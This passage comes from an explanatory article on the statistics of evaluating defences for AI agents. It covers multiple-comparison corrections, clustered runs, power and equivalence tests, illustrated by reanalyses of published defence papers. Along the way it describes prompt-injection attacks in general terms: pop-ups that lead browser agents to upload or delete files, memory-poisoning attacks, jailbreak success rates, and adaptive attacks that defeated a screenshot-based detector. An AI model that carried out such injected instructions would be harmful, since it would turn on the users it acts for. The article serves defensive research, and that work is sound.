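Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their test treats repeated runs of the same scenario as independent. Each model had about 756 runs per prompt, but these covered only 84 combinations of scenario and wording. To check whether this mattered, they kept one random run per combination and repeated the analysis with 100 random seeds. Of the 16 results that survived the correction, 13 remained significant, including all six comparisons between the neutral and safety prompts. Accounting for dependence between runs therefore removed more findings than the correction did. The check doesn't account for all dependence, because the 84 combinations come from seven scenarios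 in each of six fields, such as finance and law.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) compared seven chat models on 250 harmful prompts each. They found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs of models and applied no correction because they considered the evaluation exploratory. The argument for omitting it is that exploratory studies look for leads, and a correction would hide some real ones. Readers can also apply a correction themselves when a paper publishes its results in full.

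Most of the 14 differences remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A two-proportion test on the published rates gives the same 14 significant pairs. Bonferroni and Holm each keep nine of them, including all six that involve Mistral-7B, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps 13.

The same study's tests of defences are much less robust. They compare four defences on two models, for eight comparisons with only 20 prompts each. In each of the three best results, successful attacks fell by eight, or 40 percentage points. The p-value would be 0.0078 at best, if the defence stopped eight attacks and let no new ones through. Bonferroni and Holm both require the smallest p-value to be no higher than 0.05/8 = 0.00625, so none of the three results would be significant, while Benjamini–Hochberg would keep all three. Niloy and Rahaman rightly call these results provisional.

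Researchers who correct for multiple comparisons still have to decide which comparisons belong to the same family. *0%, 45%, or 99%* divides 54 comparisons into four families, one for each research question, and applies Holm's method within each. It argues that the questions don't compete, so pooling them would hide real effects for no benefit. After correction, 24 comparisons remain significant. Using separate families is reasonable when researchers fix them in advance, as they did here. If they chose the families afterwards, they could put an important result in a small family to make it more likely to be significant.

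When defences are ranked, the family of comparisons should include every pair that was compared, not just neighbours in the ranking. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. The ranking had eight gaps between neighbours, but Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs because the analysis compared all of them. Three of the eight gaps were then no longer significant. He argues that comparisons count even if the researcher doesn't report them.

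Whether a correction is needed depends on the claim. A test of defence C alone can support the claim that C lowers the attack success rate, if C was the defence of interest before any results were seen. The claim that the best of ten defences works needs a correction, because the best is chosen using the results of all ten. Most papers that rank defences make this second kind of claim.

### Choices that leave no trace in the table

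A correction only covers the tests that researchers count. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that when researchers choose the metric, cutoff or subset after seeing the data, the effective number of tests is much larger than the number they report.

A developer might try five versions of a warning in the agent's prompt and publish only the best. If all five are useless and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 12%, compared with 2.5% for a single version. The published table contains only one defence, so a reader can't tell that the result needs correcting.

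The number of possible analyses grows faster when developers can choose which subsets to report. WASP has three pairs of options (websites, user tasks and injection formats). For each pair, the developer can report both options together, only the first, or only the second, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible analyses of the same runs. In the running example, reporting only Reddit would raise the measured fall from 14 to 22 points.

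The main table in *PACE* shows the attack that worked best against each defence. Choosing attacks this way, after seeing the results, is a sensible way to estimate the worst case. But if a paper reports only the attack that its new defence handles best, the defence looks stronger than it is.

The scoring rule can matter even more. Niloy and Rahaman disclose that they decided what counts as harmful after seeing the results from their language model judge. With that rule, Mistral-7B is the most vulnerable model at 62%, and Llama-3.1-8B is near the bottom at 18%. With an older rule that looks for refusal phrases, Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable at 41%. Correcting for 21 pairwise comparisons cannot account for a change in ranking caused by the choice of scoring rule.

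Stopping when the result looks good also produces false positives. Suppose a developer tests a useless defence, calculates the p-value after each fifth of the tasks, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. These five checks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%, and ten checks would raise it to about 19%. Readers of the paper would see only one test on a somewhat smaller benchmark. A developer can check five times and keep the overall rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at every check. The running example's p-value of 0.017 would be slightly too high.

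### Plans, held-out tasks and primary comparisons

A plan written before the first run makes these choices visible by listing the defences, attacks, scoring rule, subsets, number of tasks and corrections. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, wrote such a plan for a test of six defences on nine models. The attack plants an instruction in the agent's long-term memory for a later session. Leong saved a list of 115 comparisons in the project's dated version history before collecting any data.

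Because there was a plan, readers can see that Leong dropped seven comparisons after the runs, all involving a model whose attack success rate was already 0% without a defence. With Holm's method, 10 of the remaining 108 comparisons were significant, compared with 12 of the full 115. The dropped model was also the one on which attack success rose from 0% to 100% when a defence was switched on, although this didn't recur after a restart. Leong reports both counts, so readers can judge the exclusion for themselves.

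The developer can also name one *primary comparison* in the plan, such as defence C against no defence on all 84 tasks, scored by whether the attack reaches its goal. The developer tests it at the full 5% level and labels everything else exploratory. The p-value of 0.017 is then significant, although it would not be under Bonferroni or Holm if C were one of ten candidates. This is valid only if the developer chose the primary comparison before seeing the data. The developer can also rank several comparisons by importance in the plan and test each in turn at 5%, stopping at the first that is not significant. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% without dividing the threshold.

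*Held-out tasks* are useful when the comparisons can't all be planned in advance, as when a developer adjusts a defence many times. The developer tries versions on one part of the benchmark and tests only the final version on the rest. The held-out result then needs no correction for the number of earlier versions, because none of them was tested on those tasks. Each attack goal should appear in only one part of the split. Otherwise, the developer could tune the defence to a goal that also appears in the final test.

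WASP's goals could be split into ten for development and 11 for the test. If the tasks were independent, a comparison on the 44 test tasks could detect a fall of about 22 percentage points or more from a 30% baseline, compared with 17 points for all 84 tasks. The held-out set also works only once, because a developer who sees a bad result, changes the defence and tests again is using it as a development set.

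Repeating the whole experiment shows how much results vary between rounds of data collection, which Holm's method doesn't cover. *0%, 45%, or 99%* did this for its main comparison, which measures how much a guardrail's score depends on the text it sees. Across 12 such gaps in score, the median change was three points, but one gap shrank from 23 points to 10.

### What a hierarchical model offers

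A *hierarchical model* estimates all ten effects together instead of deciding which ones are significant. It treats the defences' true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's average $\mu$ and variance $\gamma^2$ from the data. Each defence's estimate then moves from its measured effect $\hat\delta$ towards the average:

$$w\,\hat\delta + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + SE^2}.$$

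Noisier estimates move further toward the average. Suppose the ten defences lower the attack success rate by five points on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of five points. Defence C, with a standard error of 5.4 points, then has a weight $w$ of 0.46. Its estimated fall in attack success rate drops from 14 points to about 9, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 16. The smaller estimate is probably closer to the truth, since a defence that stands out among ten has usually benefited from some luck.

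This approach suits a developer who wants to know how much each defence helps, and it avoids a sudden change of verdict at a p-value of 0.05. It doesn't guarantee a limit on the family-wise error rate, though, and ten defences give only a rough estimate of $\gamma^2$, which widens the intervals. The model also has to allow for the shared baseline.

A hierarchical model mainly assumes that the defences are similar enough for results from one to help estimate the others. That is plausible for ten versions of a detector, but less so for nine detectors and one strict rule on the agent's actions. If the rule blocks nearly every attack, the model may wrongly pull the rule's estimate towards the detectors' average. Leong decided against a hierarchical model across the nine AI models for similar reasons. Six of them came from one family, all had been selected for being vulnerable, and in almost every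 condition the attack succeeded in either none or all of the 40 runs.

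## How many published differences could be noise

Corrections for multiple comparisons use p-values, but many papers on agent defences publish only attack success rates. A reader who knows the number of runs can still test the differences. The z-values, p-values and intervals below are calculated from published rates, except where a paper reports its own. The calculations assume independent runs unless stated otherwise, and convert each rounded rate to the nearest whole number of successful attacks.

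### Four prompts that seemed to help the attacker

AdaptiveVPI, from November 2026, is fairly large for an agent benchmark, with 540 runs per defence for each type of agent. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals in their results tables. In their first test, with fixed pop-ups, attacks on the undefended browser agent reached their goal in 482 of 540 runs (89.3%). The table shows the results for four defences that only change the agent's prompt. Three are warnings taken from earlier papers, and the fourth adds worked examples of cautious reasoning. The z-value is the difference divided by its standard error, so a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

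| Defence | Attack success rate | Change | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench warning | 89.4% | +0.2 points | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Worked examples | 90.9% | +1.7 points | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Pop-ups warning | 91.9% | +2.6 points | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| WASP warning | 93.7% | +4.4 points | 2.6 | 0.009 |

All four rates are higher than the undefended one. Zhang and colleagues fairly conclude only that the prompts do not lower the rate. But someone who ran the usual test on the last row would conclude that warning an agent about injections makes it easier to attack.

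That conclusion depends on the 540 runs being independent, but they come from 180 pages with three runs each. The WASP warning added 24 successful attack runs, equivalent to all three runs changing on eight pages. If eight pages changed in the attacker's favour and none the other way, a sign test on pages gives a p-value of 0.008. The published rates would be the same if 11 pages changed in the attacker's favour and three the other way, but the p-value would then be 0.057.

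The pages also share websites and pop-up texts. The next table shows how strongly differences in the same group would have to be correlated for the result to stop being significant, calculated with the design effect.

| Runs grouped by | Groups | Runs per group | Correlation that removes significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 180 | 3 | 0.39 |
| Website | 10 | 54 | 0.015 |
| Pop-up text | 6 | 90 | 0.009 |

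A correlation of 0.015 is tiny, so the result is very fragile as a claim about new websites. The larger t multiplier for only ten websites makes it more fragile. A claim about these 180 pages alone needs no such adjustment. But the result is also the largest of four changes on this agent, and there were four more on the agent that sees only screenshots. A Bonferroni correction for these eight comparisons requires a p-value of 0.00625 or less.

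The changes probably cluster. The attack succeeded in all 180 runs in which the pop-up's button started a download, both with and without the warning, so a third of the runs could not show an increase. The entire difference comes from runs in which the agent reached the attacker's page and then did nothing, which happened 55 times without the warning and 31 times with it. These failures seem to be concentrated in a few kinds of page. Averaged over all the defences, a pop-up offering a browser extension succeeded 87.3% of the time when its button started a download and 49.7% when it opened a login page.

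In another test in the paper, the outcome depended strongly on the attack goal. Zhang and colleagues ran the undefended browser agent on older pop-ups that state the harmful instruction openly. The attack succeeded in 59 of 63 runs when the goal was to upload a file, in none of 54 when the agent also had to delete something, and in one of 54 when it also had to edit something. The intraclass correlation within attack goals is about 0.9, so the 171 runs give little more information about how often such attacks succeed in general than three independent runs would.

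Zhang and colleagues also ran a partial replication on two other models, Gemma and Muse. They took pages that they had adapted to each defence and that had worked on the original model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and tested them on the other two with and without the defence. With the WASP warning, the attack success rate on the browser agent fell by 1.3 points for Gemma and rose by 0.2 points for Muse, so the 4.4-point increase did not recur. The Pop-ups warning, which had seemed to help the attacker slightly, lowered the rate for Muse from 96.2% to 86.0%. The replication is only partial because the pages were selected for their success against Qwen, but it is still a good reason not to tell developers that the WASP warning is harmful.

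The evidence of harm is stronger for the screenshot agent, where the three warnings raised the attack success rate from 92.0% to between 96.5% and 98.7%, with z-values from 3.1 to 5.2. All three comparisons share one set of undefended runs, so an unusually low baseline would inflate all three increases. The Pop-ups warning produced the largest increase, 6.7 points. It also raised the rate on both other models, but only by between one and two points.

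### Differences that come from replays

Zhang and colleagues scored AdaptiveVPI's detectors on recordings of the undefended agent, which makes the ordinary test misleading. WARD-2B, a small model that classifies page content as malicious or harmless, lowered the attack success rate from 89.3% to 87.0%. It raised an alarm in time to stop 12 of the 482 recorded successes, and no new successes could occur because the agent wasn't run again. The reduction on these recordings is therefore certain, though very small. The ordinary test treats the two rates as separate samples and gives a z-value of 1.1, which would wrongly suggest that the reduction could be noise.

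How often the detector would help on other pages is less certain. If the 12 runs were all the runs on four pages, WARD-2B helped on four of 180 pages, and the 95% Wilson interval for that share is 0.9% to 5.6%, even assuming the pages are independent.

Three other detectors never raised an alarm on the fixed pages, so they got exactly the undefended score. In the adaptive test, every defence had its own adapted pages and new runs, and the same three detectors scored 94.3%, 95.6% and 95.9% on the browser agent. If they raised no alarms there either, the 1.6-point spread is due entirely to chance in the search for better pop-ups and in the runs. That spread gives a rough sense of the noise in the adaptive table. The differences between the Pop-ups warning (94.8%), the worked examples (95.2%) and the smaller WARD detector (95.4%) are smaller than that, so they don't support a ranking.

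Noise is a less likely explanation for the result of SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in screenshots. Against the fixed pop-ups, it cut the browser agent's attack success rate from 89.3% to 15.9%, or 396 fewer successful runs out of 540. Even if all 54 runs on each website always ended the same way, so that the 540 runs counted as only ten, the fall would still be 4.8 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.001. It would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 combinations of defence and agent in the study.

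A difference this far beyond noise can still be a poor measure of security. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check of image complexity, and uniform borders in the browser agent's screenshots pushed most attack pages below the threshold. Once the attacker adapted the pages, the attack success rate with SnapGuard rose to 80.6%.

The adaptive attack also reversed a ranking. Against fixed pop-ups, DeAction, which checks whether each proposed action fits the user task, had an attack success rate of 70.4%, 54 points higher than SnapGuard's. Under adaptive attack, its rate was 74.1%, 6.5 points lower than SnapGuard's. SnapGuard's loss of its lead is not noise. It is less clear whether DeAction is now better, because the 6.5-point gap has a z-value of 2.5 if runs are independent but about 1.8 if the differences correlate at 0.48 within pages. DeAction also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless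 runs on the browser agent, while SnapGuard raised none.

### Results that depend on one or two tasks

When attack success rates are near zero, a single task can decide which defence looks better. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that hides parts of a web page and disables buttons that the user's task doesn't need. The paper tests it on WASP's 21 attack goals in two settings. One attack succeeded without the defence, in the first setting, and none succeeded with it. The paper correctly reports that the defence blocked that attack, but one discordant task out of 42 gives a p-value of 1.

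If the true attack success rate without a defence is one in 42, a useless defence would record zero successful attacks in 42 tasks 36% of the time. At that rate, a test of even a perfect defence would need about 330 tasks to have an 80% chance of a significant result. This 42-task test therefore provides almost no evidence for or against Prismata.

The paper's main experiments provide much stronger evidence than its test on 42 tasks, because the undefended agent was far more vulnerable in them. Across three kinds of pop-up attack, Prismata lowered the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Villa and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on a set labelled WA20, presumably 20 tasks from the WebArena benchmark. Success rates for the three kinds of attack fell from 65%, 85% and 100% to zero. If there were 20 tasks, the smallest of these drops means 13 discordant tasks, all in the defence's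 favour, and a p-value of 0.0002.

*PACE* also includes WASP among its eight benchmarks. Its reported rates are consistent with 42 tasks per injection format, and the two formats and three models give six columns of results. The defence has the lowest attack success rate in five of these, which are included in the paper's count of 62 columns where its rate is strictly lowest. The table compares the defence with the next best result, which is sometimes the undefended agent. The last column gives the lowest p-value a paired test could produce, which would require every discordant task to favour the same side.

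| Model and injection format | Successes with PACE | Next best, or better | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain text | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, link | 3 | 6 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek, plain text | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek, link | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| GPT, plain text | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| GPT, link | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |

None of PACE's five wins is significant on its own, and neither is its one loss. The combined results are more convincing, with 25 successful attacks without a defence and five with PACE across all six columns. The columns reuse the same attack goals on three models, so their results are not fully independent, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

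The paper's ablation study, which switches parts of the defence on and off, has only 12 WASP tasks per format, so one successful attack raises the attack success rate by 8.3 percentage points. For plain-text injections, the rate is zero with the permission check alone, 8.3% when a second component is added, and zero again with all three components. The outcome of a single task accounts for both changes, so they are weak evidence that the second component made the agent less secure or that the third made it more secure. Li and colleagues ran the study once with a single seed and explicitly do not claim that any component has a significant effect.

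### Why significant effects are often too large

When power is low, significant results can greatly exaggerate the true effect. In the running example, the paired standard error is 5.4 percentage points, so a measured fall must be at least 10.6 points to be significant. If the true fall is five points, the measured fall reaches that threshold about 15% of the time, and it is then more than twice the true fall.

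The table shows how this depends on the true fall, assuming the standard error stays at 5.4 points and measured falls follow a bell curve around the true fall.

| True fall | Chance of a significant fall | Average measured fall when significant | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8% | 13.0 points | 4.3 times |
| 5 points | 15% | 13.4 points | 2.7 times |
| 10 points | 46% | 14.7 points | 1.5 times |
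| 15 points | 79% | 16.9 points | 1.1 times |
| 20 points | 96% | 20.5 points | 1.02 times |

The developer measured a fall of 14 points. Statistically significant results average close to 14 points whether the true effect is five points or ten, so the measured fall alone can't show how much of it is luck.

The exaggeration comes from selection. If the developer would have published the result whatever it was, the estimate is right on average, even with 84 tasks. The estimate is biased if papers are published, or readers notice them, only when a defence passes the test. A second experiment on new tasks removes this bias if the developer reports its result either way.

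Low power also increases the share of significant results that come from useless defences. A useless defence has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help at the usual threshold. Suppose researchers test 100 defences, of which 50 are useless and 50 lower the attack success rate by five points. On average, about 1.3 useless defences and 7.5 working ones will show a significant fall, so 14% of the apparent successes are false. The table repeats this calculation for other assumptions.

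| Share of tested defences that work | False share if the true fall is 5 points | False share if the true fall is 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 3% |
| 10% | 60% | 22% |

Nobody knows which row describes research on agent defences. Most published defences were probably designed for a good reason, which favours the first row, but a team that tries many versions of a prompt and publishes the best may be closer to the second. The table also assumes independent tasks, a single test per defence and an honest choice of attack. If any of these assumptions fails, the share of published differences that are false is probably higher.

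### What papers report about uncertainty

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports more about uncertainty than the papers discussed so far. It studies attacks on an agent's long-term memory, in which an attacker influences what the agent learns from earlier experiences. Its 95% intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples whole test cases, because one case can contain several questions. The table shows average results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash over five kinds of attack. The z-values are recalculations that treat each row and the undefended agent as separate samples.

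| Defence | Attack success rate | Reported 95% interval | z against no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 55.9 to 61.8% | |
| Keyword Filter | 58.8% | 55.9 to 61.8% | 0 |
| Memory Sanitization | 58.5% | 55.6 to 61.6% | 0.1 |
| LLM-Judge | 57.5% | 54.4 to 60.4% | 0.6 |
| Task Shield | 54.3% | 51.3 to 57.4% | 2.1 |
| A-MemGuard | 50.6% | 47.7 to 53.5% | 3.9 |

Pan and colleagues note that the intervals of the lighter defences overlap heavily with the undefended one, so they treat the evidence of improvement as limited. That is right for Memory Sanitization and LLM-Judge. Task Shield's interval also overlaps, but its difference from the undefended agent has a z-value of 2.1, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.04. All the defences faced the same cases, so an interval for the paired difference would probably be narrower and could show whether there is an improvement. The published intervals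 may somewhat understate the uncertainty, because the 1,016 cases come from only 235 scenarios.

The averages don't show how much A-MemGuard's effect varied by kind of attack. Against attacks that change the order in which the agent processes its experiences, it reduced the success rate from 56.8% to 21.4%, and the two intervals are far apart. It did little against the other four kinds. On Claude Sonnet 5, it seemed to help attackers who planted fabricated evidence, raising their success rate from 19.1% to 30.7%. The p-value for that increase is about 0.004 if the samples are treated as independent. Five defences, five kinds of attack and two models give 50 comparisons, so the increase would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction unless a paired test gave a low enough p-value.

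Other papers report less of the information readers need to judge whether a difference is noise. Villa and colleagues report standard deviations over three repeats of each main experiment, which show how much the results vary from run to run but not how much they depend on the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues report a confidence interval for their small adaptive test, but only point estimates in the main tables. They write that they call no difference significant without a test, and they name the right one, McNemar's test with Holm's correction, but they don't apply it to those tables. In their abstract, they nevertheless count the columns in which the defence has the lowest rate, which gives a lead of one task the same weight as a lead of 50 points.

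Publishing the outcome of every task under every defence would be a small addition to a paper, and the most useful one. Readers could then build the paired table themselves, group the tasks by website or attack goal, and apply whatever correction suits their question. The release checklist in *PACE* includes the results of individual runs, subject to the benchmarks' licences.

### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

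A p-value above 0.05 means that the data did not show a difference. It doesn't mean that the two defences are equally good, since a small enough experiment will find no significant difference between almost any two defences. To show that they are practically equal, a developer needs an *equivalence test*:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
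2. Calculate the 90% confidence interval for the difference.
3. Conclude that the defences are equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

The procedure uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests whether the first defence is worse than the second by more than the margin, and the other tests whether it is better by more than the margin.

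AdaptiveVPI found almost no difference with the VPI-Bench warning, at 89.4% against 89.3%. If runs are independent, the 90% interval for the difference is −2.9 to 3.3 points, which shows equivalence within five points but not within two. If differences correlate at 0.05 within websites, the interval widens to about −6.4 to 6.8 points and no longer shows equivalence within five points for new websites.

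The same test applies to claims that a defence leaves the agent as useful as before. Without attacks, Prismata lowered the share of user tasks completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, which Villa and colleagues describe as preserving most of the agent's usefulness. Their standard deviations over three runs give a 90% interval for the loss of roughly one to six percentage points. That is acceptable to a developer willing to lose ten points, but not to one with a limit of five. The interval covers only variation between runs on the same tasks.

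Showing equivalence usually takes more tasks than finding a difference of the same size. Suppose two defences both have a true attack success rate of 15%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing that they are within five points. With separate samples, this takes about 874 tasks per defence, compared with 683 to detect a real fall from 15% to 10%. With the running example's paired standard error and 84 tasks, the developer can reliably show equivalence only within about 16 points, which is more than the fall they measured.

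The margin within which two defences count as equivalent has to depend on how often attacks succeed. Two points may be negligible when attacks succeed 30% of the time, but when the rate is about 1%, a two-point margin would count two defences as equivalent even if one let through three times as many attacks as the other. Showing that two defences with true attack success rates of 2% are within one point of each other takes about 3,360 tasks per defence.

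Keyword Filter's score in *MemForm* is identical to the undefended score because the filter never changed or rejected a record. The paper's intervention logs are much better evidence of this than a statistical test could be.

A tie can also mean that the attacks were too weak. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) compared its own system, ELBA, with CaMeL, an earlier system that plans actions separately from reading untrusted text. Both systems restrict what an agent's code can do with untrusted data. Both resisted all 105 injections in AgentDojo's Slack setting with each of four models. If the tasks were independent, each system's true attack success rate would be below 2.8% with 95% confidence, so the result would show equivalence within three points against these attacks. The 105 tasks share only five attack goals, which weakens even that conclusion.

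But both systems also resisted every attack with their security policies switched off. The models were evidently ignoring these injections without the policies' help, so the test could not measure what the policies add. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a harsher test for ELBA, in which any part of the agent that reads an injection is forced to carry it out. ELBA resisted all 735 injections on every model with its policies on, but only 425 to 621, depending on the model, with them off. Adding more of the standard attacks would probably not have revealed this difference.
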